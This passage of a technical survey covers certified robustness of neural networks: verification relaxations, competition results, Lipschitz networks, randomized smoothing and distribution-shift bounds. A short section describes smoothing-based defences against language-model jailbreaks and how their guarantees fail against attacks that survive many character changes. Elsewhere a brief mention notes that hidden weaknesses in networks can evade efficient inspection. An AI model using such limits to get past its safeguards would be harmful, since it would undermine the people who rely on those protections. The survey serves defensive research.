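*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) cites an earlier proof that the triangle method is inexact for every ReLU network that computes this function, so rewriting the network cannot make the method exact.

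*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this matters in practice. Many certifiers of the time used quicker, looser versions of the triangle, and others worked with the dual of the optimization problem. Salman and colleagues proved that all of these have the same best possible bound, then used more than 22 CPU-years to compute it for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. It was only slightly better than the bounds from faster certifiers. The smallest successful attacks were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. Weak attacks could explain part of this gap, but the bound on robust error was also well above the exact value where an exact verifier could compute it.

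*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past this barrier by relaxing each neuron together with all its separate inputs instead of only their weighted sum, and its fast certifier beats the best possible triangle bound. In the maximum example, the extra inequality $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) \le 1-x_2$ lowers the bound to the exact value of 1. Multi-neuron relaxations go further and describe the joint behaviour of several neurons.

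Mao and colleagues prove that these are incomplete too, even if they use the tightest possible convex region for every layer. In their example, the first layer has two outputs, $u_1$ and $u_2$, which can be (2, 0) or (0, 2) but never (1, 1), because they add up to at most 1 whenever both are positive. The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$, whose true minimum is 1. A convex region that contains (2, 0) and (0, 2) must also contain their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output is 0, so the certifier cannot prove any lower bound above 0. Multiplying the final output by a large constant can make the error arbitrarily large. Describing several layers jointly does not fix this unless the relaxation covers the whole network, because extra layers that pass their inputs on unchanged can separate the two parts.

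For every function that a ReLU network can compute, there is some network computing it for which the best layer-by-layer multi-neuron relaxation is exact. The proof adds a final stage that clips the output to its true range, so building this network requires already knowing the range that the relaxation is meant to find. A more practical remedy is to split the problem at an undecided neuron, which can be on for some allowed inputs and off for others. The certifier handles the two cases separately, which gives tighter bounds, and splits again if necessary. This procedure, called branch and bound, is complete. It never needs more cases with multi-neuron relaxations than with single-neuron ones, and in one example it needs exponentially fewer, although each case takes more computation.

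### Networks trained to be verified

Worst-case hardness matters most to someone who has to check a network that someone else trained. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under cryptographic assumptions, efficient inspection cannot always distinguish a sound network from one with a hidden weakness. Someone who trains their own network can make it easy to verify, for example by including the certifier's bounds in the training objective. Salman and colleagues note that one exact verifier is fast on networks trained this way and much slower on normally trained ones.

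*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the July 2026 results of an annual competition that tests verifiers on shared problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast linear bounds that run on graphics processors. In the main track it settled 3,164 problems (1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples), and Vibecheck came second with 3,108. One set of problems consists of random satisfiability formulas with up to 100 variables, translated into ReLU networks much as above. The right answers are known in advance, so these problems help to expose bugs. Another set includes networks rewritten to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes them harder to verify.

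A verification method that is sound on paper can still give wrong answers when implemented. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and an early prototype gave 955. Rounding errors add to the problem because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, which computers do not provide.

For another set of problems, the competition drew on image classifiers that Ladner and colleagues describe as state of the art in certified training. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network:

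| Images | ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, wider network | 1/255 | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. At 2/255, the wider CIFAR-10 network has the lower certified accuracy but might be more robust, since its accuracy under attack could be as high as 74.6%, compared with at most 72.6% for the narrower one. Computing time therefore already limits what researchers can prove about their best networks. At 8/255, undecided images are rare, and certified accuracy is low mostly because the networks are inaccurate or not robust. Progress at that budget has been slow. Baader and colleagues cited a certified accuracy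 of 32.0% as the best in 2019.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods based on the Lipschitz constant the unquestioned leaders at 8/255, ahead of ReLU networks. Once the constant is known, certifying an input takes only one run of the network, but Froese and colleagues show that finding the constant for an arbitrary network is itself NP-hard. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a quick upper bound, which Brau and colleagues describe as typically far too pessimistic. With ten layers that each have a constant of 2, the product is 1,024, even if the network never amplifies a change in its input that much.

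Researchers avoid this by building the network from operations that preserve length, so that the product stays at 1. Hu and colleagues use rotations and reflections. They also prove that a convolution, the standard way to combine neighbouring pixels, preserves the length of a single-channel image with wrap-around edges only if it does no more than shift the image and flip its sign. Their network therefore uses shifts instead of convolutions. It has no attention layers, the main component of language models, because these lack a simple Lipschitz bound.

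This network, from January 2026, certifies 55.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 budget of 108/255. That budget covers nearly every ℓ∞ change of 2/255 and many other changes. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, versions with one to two billion parameters raised certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 by up to 8 percentage points over earlier Lipschitz networks. These networks kept improving as they grew, whereas earlier designs had gained little from extra size.

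## Certificates obtained by adding random noise

Randomized smoothing derives its certificate from a vote over noisy copies of the input, without analysing the network itself. It therefore works for any classifier, including networks too large for exact verification.

### From votes to a safe radius

Take any classifier $f$, called the base classifier. To classify an image, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in it, run $f$ on the result, and repeat with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier outputs the class that $f$ returns most often. Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ returns this class on a noisy copy, and $p_B$ the probability that it returns the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no ℓ2 change shorter than

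$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the smoothed prediction. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is about −1.28.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5, and $f$ classifies 90% of the noisy copies as "cat" and the other 10% as "dog". Then the radius is $R = 0.25 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64$. If $f$ classified 99% of the copies as "cat", the radius would be 1.16.

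The proof bounds how many votes an adversary can win by moving the image, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all base classifiers that answer "cat" on 90% of the cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the move, 1.28σ from the image. After a move of length $r$, its share for "cat" is $\Phi(1.28 - r/\sigma)$, which falls to 50% at $r = 1.28\sigma = 0.64$. Someone who knows only the vote share cannot certify a larger radius, because $f$ might be this worst-case classifier. For a linear classifier the radius is exact, so at point A in the plane it would be 2.12, the true distance to the boundary.

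For a neural network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and used a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the network classifies 90,000 copies as "cat", the bound is about 89.7% and the radius drops only from 0.64 to 0.63. But even if it classifies all 100,000 as "cat", the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, and a million copies would raise this limit only to about 4.3σ. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

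The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of roughly 194, about 300 times the radius in the example. The base classifier must recognise the image despite this noise, so researchers train it on noisy images or put a denoising network in front of it. Raising σ increases the radius for a given vote share but makes the votes less accurate.

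### Small changes to every pixel

An ℓ∞ adversary who changes each of $d$ numbers by $t$ makes an ℓ2 change of $t\sqrt{d}$. An ℓ2 radius of $R$ therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only $R/\sqrt{d}$. A 224-by-224 colour image has $d$ = 150,528, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 0.0026, or 0.66 grey levels on a scale of 0 to 255. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same ℓ2 radius guarantees 4.6 grey levels.

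Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms. Three papers from 2020 show that other kinds of noise cannot help much for ℓ∞. Their results cover all ℓp norms with $p$ above 2, where the ℓp norm is the $p$-th root of the sum of the $p$-th powers of the absolute changes.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider continuous noise drawn independently for each coordinate from the same symmetric distribution, with standard deviation σ. A certificate based only on the vote share must hold for every base classifier with that share, so one bad classifier is enough to limit it. Their bad classifier uses only the sum of all the coordinates, or the total brightness of the image. It answers "cat" if the noisy copy's total exceeds the original's by at most $s$, and "dog" otherwise. They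 choose $s$ so that "cat" gets a share $p_A$ of the votes.

Random changes to different pixels mostly cancel, so the total noise $S$ has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a variable strays far from its mean, gives

$$1 - p_A = \Pr[S \ge s] \le \frac{d\sigma^2}{2s^2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s \le \sigma\sqrt{\frac{d}{2(1-p_A)}}.$$

The adversary's changes do not cancel. Adding $t$ to every coordinate raises the total by $td$, and once this exceeds $s$, most noisy copies are "dog". The certified ℓ∞ radius can therefore be at most

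$$\frac{s}{d} \le \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2(1-p_A)\,d}}.$$

In the ℓp norm, the same change has length $t\,d^{1/p}$, so the limit shrinks like $1/d^{1/2-1/p}$. At $p = 2$ the exponent is zero, so the limit does not depend on the dimension.

In the earlier example (σ = 0.5 and 90% of the votes), this limit is 0.73 of a grey level on the large image. Gaussian noise certifies 0.42, so no noise of this kind can certify a radius more than 1.75 times as large at that vote share. Noise that is uniform over an interval for each pixel is much worse. Kumar and colleagues show that its radius is below $2\sqrt{3}\,\sigma/d$, about 0.003 of a grey level here, even when the vote is unanimous. To certify eight grey levels from 90% of the votes, independent noise would need a standard deviation of at least 5.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

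Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, also allow noise that is correlated between pixels. Suppose that for every base classifier, a lead of more than Δ over the runner-up guarantees a stable prediction at ℓp budget $r$. Then for at least 99% of the pixels, the variance of the noise must be at least a constant times

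$$r^2\, d^{\,1-2/p}\,\frac{1-\Delta}{\Delta^2}.$$

For ℓ∞ this grows in proportion to $d$. The noise has to make every allowed move hard to detect, since a base classifier could otherwise detect it and change its answer. Hiding moves in many directions at once takes a lot of noise.

However, the constant is small. For eight grey levels and a vote of 90% to 10%, the explicit bound on the average variance requires a standard deviation of only about 0.24 on the large image. The theorem shows how the noise must grow with dimension, but at this image size it does not rule out useful correlated noise.

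Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, go further and let the noise distribution depend on the image in any way. Unlimited noise would make every prediction stable and useless, so they add a mild condition on accuracy. For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier must have vote shares on them that differ by at least a fixed amount. If a certificate is to work for votes only slightly above 50%, relative to that amount, its radius is at most of order

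$$\min\big(1,\; d^{\,1/p-1/2}\big).$$

For ℓ∞ this is $1/\sqrt{d}$. Gaussian noise achieves the same order, so dividing its ℓ2 radius by $\sqrt{d}$ is optimal among methods of this kind, up to a constant factor. The proof covers two classes, but it extends to the usual multiclass certificates, which treat the top two classes separately.

### Getting around the limits

The bounds with explicit constants are proportional to the noise level σ, so they allow a larger radius if the classifier can tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues argue that a classifier can tolerate more noise on larger images because it can average neighbouring pixels. Averaging seven-by-seven blocks of a 224-by-224 image reduces the noise by a factor of seven, so σ can be seven times as large, which keeps the ℓ∞ radius the same as for a 32-by-32 image. However, *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues,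 2022) reports that in practice certified ℓ2 radii are similar on small and large images, so the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images get larger.

A certificate can also use more information than the vote share. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* that the limits come from the certificates, not from smoothing itself. They measured vote shares on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise in a ball, then enlarged the ball slightly. The share rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images, which proves that the standard certificate underestimates the smoothed classifier's robustness for those images. Measuring votes under enough different noise distributions would determine its exact robustness, but in their proof the number of distributions grows exponentially with the dimension.

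Measurements that take less computation have brought smaller gains. Yang and colleagues cite a method that computes many statistics of the base classifier but is 100 times slower. Li and colleagues report that using the gradient of the vote share helps only slightly and takes many samples.

Li and colleagues instead measure a second vote share under a different noise distribution. They build on *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, in which Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) observed that high-dimensional Gaussian noise almost always has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the base classifier almost never receives a lightly altered image. Both groups therefore use distributions that produce short noise more often. Li and colleagues take their second vote using only the shorter noise. If the base classifier is correct on every copy whose noise is shorter than some fixed percentile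 of Gaussian noise lengths, then for large enough $d$ the certified ℓ2 radius is at least $0.02\,\sigma\sqrt{d}$. This gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ, which does not shrink as $d$ grows. With σ = 0.5, that is about 2.5 grey levels.

This result is consistent with the limit of Yang and colleagues, which applies to certificates that use a single vote share. The result requires the second vote to be exactly unanimous, but a finite sample can only show that it is nearly unanimous. In simulations, this uncertainty quickly suppressed the certified radius's growth with dimension, although the method still certified larger radii than the standard one.

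Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two interleaved halves, take a vote on each, and add the vote shares. An adversary has to divide the budget between the halves, and the certified radius is

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_1)+\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the top class's shares on the two halves. If both are 90% and σ is 0.5, the radius is 0.91 instead of 0.64. With base classifiers trained on noisy images, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rose from 42.4% to 50.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 48.4% to 52.0% on ImageNet. The gains were larger with a denoiser (10.1 and 7.2 percentage points), but there Xia and colleagues put the noisy halves back together before denoising. Each vote then depends on both halves, which the proof does not allow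 for. They justify this step by assuming that the attack hardly affects the denoiser.

The paper presents the method as a remedy for an ℓ2 radius that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{d}$ in dimension $d$. The bound it cites for this is $5/\sqrt{d}$ times the radius of a ball that contains a given share of the noise. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, that ball's radius grows like $\sqrt{d}$, so the bound stays near 5σ as $d$ increases. The paper's plot of the decline sets σ to $1/\sqrt{d}$. When the two halves get equal votes, the method multiplies the radius by about 1.4, regardless of $d$.

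### Certified accuracy and its cost

The best noise level σ increases with the perturbation budget. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, therefore choose σ separately for each image. An adversary might perturb the image to change this choice, so they use a second smoothed classifier to choose σ and certify that the choice stays the same within some radius of the image. The final certified radius is the smaller of this radius and the one certified for the main classifier.

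The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. The denoiser rows are Sun and colleagues' measurements of an earlier method, which uses a diffusion model to remove the noise before classifying the image.

| Method | Noisy copies | ℓ2 budget 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each budget | 100,000 | 67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Xia and colleagues, no denoiser, best σ for each budget | 100,000 | 70.6% | 58.4% | 44.1% | 29.0% |
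| Denoiser, σ = 0.5 | 10,000 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser, σ = 1 | 10,000 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen per image | 10,000 | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

The accuracy of zero is due to sampling, since even 10,000 unanimous votes certify a budget of at most 3.2σ, or 1.6 for σ = 0.5. Choosing σ per image avoids this drop, but a fixed σ of 0.5 gives higher accuracy at every budget up to 1.5. Cohen and colleagues tested only 500 images, so their percentages have a margin of error of about four points. On a 224-by-224 image, even a budget of 1, where accuracy is 52.4%, covers only ℓ∞ changes of less than one grey level.

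On CIFAR-10, the denoiser with σ = 0.25 certifies 57.0% of images at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, about as many as the Lipschitz network of Hu and colleagues at a budget of 0.42. The smoothed classifier needs 10,000 runs per image instead of one. Those runs took 14 seconds on a recent graphics card, or 23 seconds when σ was chosen separately for each image.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of this sampling with a calculation and reports nearly tenfold faster certification. At an ℓ1 budget of 3 on CIFAR-10, its method has a certified accuracy of 81.0%, compared with 29.2% for the method of Yang and colleagues. The calculation treats the network as linear around each input. Real networks are nonlinear, so the result is a proof only if there is also a bound on the error of that approximation.

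### Language models

Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that a language model reads tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so adding 0.3 to a word is meaningless. Defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse) therefore change the text at random.

SmoothLLM, an early defence of this kind, changes random characters in $N$ copies of a prompt and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are jailbroken. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If the changes disable the attack in each copy with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

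$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With ten copies and α = 0.8, this probability is 99.4%. With α = 0.4 it is 37%, so voting helps only when the changes usually disable the attack. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) analyses the general framework behind such defences and proposes one that works on closed models because it needs no access to their parameters.

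The SmoothLLM certificate calculates α by assuming that an attack always fails once at least $k$ characters of the attacker's added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds. In tests with two kinds of attack, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, without dropping abruptly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after $k$ changes, and estimates the decline in success rate from data. Both versions make an assumption about the attack, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who finds a prompt that still works after many random character changes. A Gaussian certificate, by contrast, covers every change within its budget.

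## Guarantees on data from a new distribution

The certificates for networks and for noisy votes cover small changes to individual inputs. Often the whole distribution changes instead, for example when a hospital uses a model trained on another hospital's patients. In domain adaptation, a learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution $P$ and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution $Q$, and must produce a classifier with low error under $Q$.

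### Two rules that fit the same data

Suppose each input is a number. All training inputs lie between 0 and 1, but under $Q$ only 70% do, and the other 30% lie between 1 and 2. There are two possible labelling rules. Rule 1 labels inputs red below 0.5 and blue above it. Rule 2 does the same up to 1 but labels every input above 1 red.

The learner receives the same data whichever rule is correct. For an input above 1, any answer is wrong under exactly one of the rules, so the classifier's error rates under the two rules add up to at least 30%, and one of them is at least 15%. More data of the same kinds cannot help, but a single labelled example from above 1 would show which rule is correct. Because this can happen whenever $Q$ contains unfamiliar inputs, *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) studies learners that may refuse to answer.

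### The error bound

A guarantee therefore needs assumptions that connect $P$ and $Q$. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, published the best-known bound of this kind in 2006. For every classifier $h$ in a chosen class,

$$\text{err}_Q(h) \le \text{err}_P(h) + d + \lambda.$$

The divergence $d$ is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the class, between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the set of inputs on which the pair disagrees. The last term, λ, is the sum of the errors under $P$ and $Q$ of the best joint classifier, the one in the class that minimizes this sum.

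The proof compares $h$ with the best joint classifier $h^*$. Under $Q$, $h$ can err only where $h^*$ errs or the two disagree. Their probability of disagreeing is at most $d$ higher under $Q$ than under $P$, and under $P$ they disagree only where at least one of them errs. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

If the class contains only Rule 1 and Rule 2, then $d = 0.3$, because the rules disagree only above 1. One of them is correct everywhere, so λ = 0. The bound is then 30%, which equals the error of a learner that picks the wrong rule.

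If the class contains every possible function, $d$ is the total variation distance, which can be 1 even for a barely visible shift. If it contains only "always red" and "always blue", $d$ is always zero, but λ is usually large. For a class with a finite VC dimension, the learner can estimate $d$ from unlabelled inputs, but it needs labels from $Q$ to estimate λ.

### Covariate shift is not enough

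If the training error, $d$ and λ are all small, the error under $Q$ is small too. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift, the assumption that each input keeps its correct label, cannot replace either a small $d$ or a small λ for any algorithm without labels from $Q$.

The example with two rules shows why $d$ has to be small. Covariate shift holds and λ is zero, yet no learner can guarantee an error below 15%. If all of $Q$ lay above 1, this limit would rise to 50%.

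Ben-David and colleagues show that λ has to be small by using points that alternate along a line. The points are positions 1 to 2,000, and the class consists of cut-off rules, which answer "red" below a cut-off and "blue" above it. Training inputs are spread evenly over the odd positions and are all blue, while new inputs are spread evenly over the even positions and are all red. Two cut-off rules disagree on an interval, and every interval contains nearly as many odd positions as even ones, so $d$ is 0.001. Covariate shift holds because no position occurs in both datasets. But "always blue" makes no training errors and is wrong on every new input, and for every cut-off, the errors under $P$ and $Q$ add up to at least 100%.

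A better algorithm would not help, because the learner would receive exactly the same data if the even positions were blue as well. By the two-point argument, it therefore errs on at least half the new inputs in one of the two cases. The problem remains even if the odd and even positions are not fully separated. Ben-David and colleagues note that every missing point can be given a tiny probability under $P$, too small to matter in a realistic sample.

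Reweighting, a common method that gives more weight to training examples resembling the new inputs, can also increase the error. Suppose that 70% of training inputs are blue and lie near 0, the other 30% are red and lie near 10, and the classifier must give the same answer everywhere. Ordinary training chooses "blue". If all new inputs lie near 10, reweighting changes the answer to "red". This lowers the error from 100% to zero if the new inputs are red, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are blue. The learner has the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell from the data whether reweighting will help.

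### Matching representations

The error bound inspired a popular training method. A network turns each input into a list of features, called a representation, and a classifier works on those features. Training pushes the features to have the same distribution under $P$ and $Q$, so that $d$ vanishes, while keeping the training error low. However, this method does not control λ, and matching the distributions can increase it.

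*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Training inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and are red above −½. New inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and are red below 1½. The rule "red between −½ and 1½" is perfect on both. A representation that adds 1 to negative inputs and subtracts 1 from positive ones spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so their distributions match exactly. But the training inputs are now red above ½, and the new ones are red below ½. For every classifier on these features, the error rates under $P$ and $Q$ add up to 100%, so λ has risen from 0 to 1.

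Matching also fails whenever the labels have different frequencies. Suppose that 30% of training inputs and 70% of new inputs are red. If the features have the same distribution in both cases, a classifier labels the same share $s$ of inputs red in each. It errs on at least $|s - 0.3|$ of the training inputs and at least $|s - 0.7|$ of the new ones, which add up to at least 40%. A classifier with no training error must therefore err on at least 40% of new inputs. Zhao and colleagues prove a more general lower bound that also covers imperfect matching, and their experiments on real datasets agree with it. They suggest aligning the label frequencies as well, but this would not help in their first example, where half the inputs are red under both distributions.

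*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) argues that requiring representations to have the same distribution in the training and new data is often far too strict, and that a representation can discard information the classifier needs. It proposes a bound based on how much of the region where new inputs occur the training inputs cover.

### When training data cover the new inputs

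A natural way to require coverage is to limit the density ratio, which is how many times more common an input is under $Q$ than under $P$. If the ratio never exceeds 2 and covariate shift holds, a classifier's error at most doubles. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that this bound is useful only if the learner can make the training error very small. For example, a training error of 30% may become 60% under $Q$.

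It might seem enough that some simple classifier is perfect under $Q$. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, showed in 2012 that it is not. For any number $N$ of possible inputs, there is a class of VC dimension 1 for which no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most η with probability $1-\delta$ from fewer than

$$\sqrt{\big(1-2(\eta+\delta)\big)N}$$

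labelled and unlabelled examples in total. This holds for η + δ below ½, even if the density ratio never exceeds 2 and some member of the class is perfect under $Q$.

A simple case explains the square root. Suppose there are a trillion possible inputs, half of them red and half blue, in no discernible pattern. $P$ covers them all evenly, while $Q$ covers only the inputs of one colour. Either "always red" or "always blue" is then a perfect classifier under $Q$. To find out which, the learner needs an input that appears in both the labelled sample from $P$ and the unlabelled sample from $Q$. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, the chance of a shared input is about 1%. The formula gives a minimum of about 775,000 examples for η = δ = 0.1, whereas one labelled example from $Q$ would be enough.

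For images, $N$ is extremely large. Ben-David and Urner also give nearly matching upper bounds. Most of the examples in these bounds can be unlabelled, and unlabelled data are often much cheaper than labelled data.

The difficulty disappears if nearby inputs usually have the same label, because the learner can then give each new input the label of its nearest training example. Ben-David presents a guarantee for this method under covariate shift and a bounded density ratio. But one term in the guarantee shrinks only as $m^{-1/(k+1)}$ for $m$ training examples with $k$ features. Halving this term requires 8 times as much data with two features and $2^{3073}$ times as much with the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image.

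### When a few inputs are rarely covered

Density ratios are seldom bounded everywhere. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (Adil and Błasiok, 2025) studies the case where the ratio exceeds $B$ on a small part of $Q$. The task is to estimate the average of an unknown function under $Q$ from labelled examples drawn from $P$. For example, if the function is 1 where a given classifier errs and 0 elsewhere, its average is the classifier's error under $Q$.

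If the ratio exceeds $B$ on a region with probability $2\eta$ under $Q$, estimating the average under $Q$ to within $\eta$ takes at least on the order of $B/\eta$ labelled examples, even for a learner who knows both distributions exactly. The proof is another two-point argument. The region has probability at most $2\eta/B$ under $P$, so a smaller sample will probably miss it. The learner then cannot tell a function that is zero everywhere from one that is 1 only in this region, although their averages under $Q$ differ by $2\eta$.

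For example, if η is 1% and $B$ is 100, the region contains 2% of new inputs but at most 0.02% of training inputs. A set of 500 training examples then has at least a 90% chance of including none from the region, so nobody can tell whether the classifier is always right or always wrong there. Adil and Błasiok also give an algorithm that, given accurate enough estimates of both distributions, needs on the order of $B^2/\eta^2$ labelled examples if the ratio rarely exceeds $B/4$ under $Q$.

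In high dimensions, even a modest shift can produce enormous ratios. If the inputs have 3,072 independent Gaussian features and the mean of each moves by a tenth of its standard deviation, the ratio exceeds 4 million for half of all new inputs. Such inputs have a probability of about one in 67 million under $P$, so even a very large training set would probably contain none. The lower bound allows any function, however irregular, so a learner that can assume more about the function may need far fewer examples.

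### A certificate for bounded shifts

In their paper on distribution shift, Kumar and colleagues give a guarantee that requires neither labels from $Q$ nor a bounded density ratio. It covers every $Q$ within a stated Wasserstein distance $w$ of $P$, where each input may move but keeps its label. Unlike in randomized smoothing, the model adds random noise to each input only once, so there is no vote. If $\text{acc}_P$ and $\text{acc}_Q$ are the accuracies of this randomized model, then

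$$|\text{acc}_P - \text{acc}_Q| \le \psi(w).$$

The function ψ depends on the noise. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ and ℓ2 distances, it is

$$\psi(w) = 2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{w}{2\sigma}\right) - 1,$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

The proof starts with one input that moves a distance $t$. The distribution of its noisy copies moves with it, and the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is ψ(t). The label has not changed, so the chance of a correct answer can change by at most ψ(t), whatever the classifier. The change in accuracy over all inputs is therefore at most the average of ψ(t). Because ψ grows more slowly as $t$ increases, this average is at most ψ of the average distance, which is at most ψ(w).

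With σ = 0.5 and $w$ = 0.2, ψ is about 0.16. A randomized model with 80% accuracy on $P$ therefore has at least 64% accuracy on every such $Q$, including one chosen by an adversary who uses the whole budget on the most vulnerable images.

Distances between pixel values measure changes in lighting poorly, so Kumar and colleagues also add noise to the settings of an image transformation. For example, a colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by different powers of two, and its size is the Euclidean length of the vector of exponents. Doubling the red and halving the green changes the pixels greatly but is a shift of only 1.41. With Gaussian noise of σ = 10 on the exponents, this shift lowers accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points.

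Some kinds of noise cancel a shift completely. If the model rotates the hues of an image by a random angle from the full circle, an earlier rotation makes no difference, and ψ is zero. This gave a CIFAR-10 network a certified accuracy of 87.9% under hue shifts of any size. For colour shifts, the model kept one randomly chosen colour channel and rescaled it, which gave a certified accuracy of 87.1%. Computing a certificate at 99.9% confidence from 100,000 samples took about 25 seconds. The same theorem applies to altered training data.

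This certificate is consistent with the impossibility theorems because it assumes that every new input is an altered version of a training input with the same label. In the example with alternating positions, all training inputs are blue and all new inputs are red, so the Wasserstein distance is infinite.

The certificate also gives no guarantee for a $Q$ beyond distance $w$. Choosing a larger $w$ extends the range, but for Gaussian noise ψ(w) then approaches 1 and the guaranteed accuracy falls to zero. A hue certificate covers only rotations of hue, so if new images are also blurred, their distance from the old ones is infinite, even if the blur is barely visible.

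### Small shifts and sensitive models

The noise is essential because without it a tiny Wasserstein shift can raise the error from zero to 100%. Suppose every training input is labeled red and lies at 0.001, and the classifier outputs "red" above zero and "blue" below. Moving every input left by 0.002 makes every prediction wrong.

If a model's loss (a numerical penalty for wrong answers) has a Lipschitz constant of $L$, a shift of $w$ that preserves labels raises the average loss by at most $Lw$. The error rate has no finite $L$, because predictions jump from right to wrong at the decision boundary. Adding noise to the input smooths out this jump. With σ = 0.5, the shift of 0.002 can change the randomized model's accuracy by at most 0.16 percentage points. But the noise often carries inputs across the boundary, so the model is right only about 50% of the time even before the shift.

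Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, instead state the bound $Lw$ under covariate shift, where it can fail. Suppose that inputs just left of zero are red, inputs just right of it are blue, and nearly all training inputs lie on the left. A classifier that always answers "red" has no sensitivity, so $L = 0$. But a tiny covariate shift that moves the inputs to the right of zero raises its error from nearly zero to 100%. Their proof keeps the label fixed when the input moves, but under covariate shift the label depends on the input's new position.

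### Whether the assumptions hold and can be checked

Covariate shift is plausible for some tasks. Ben-David gives the example of part-of-speech tagging, where a change of subject matter hardly affects the correct tags. Covariate shift is less plausible when a spam filter is moved to a different mailbox, because one person may want a newsletter that another considers spam.

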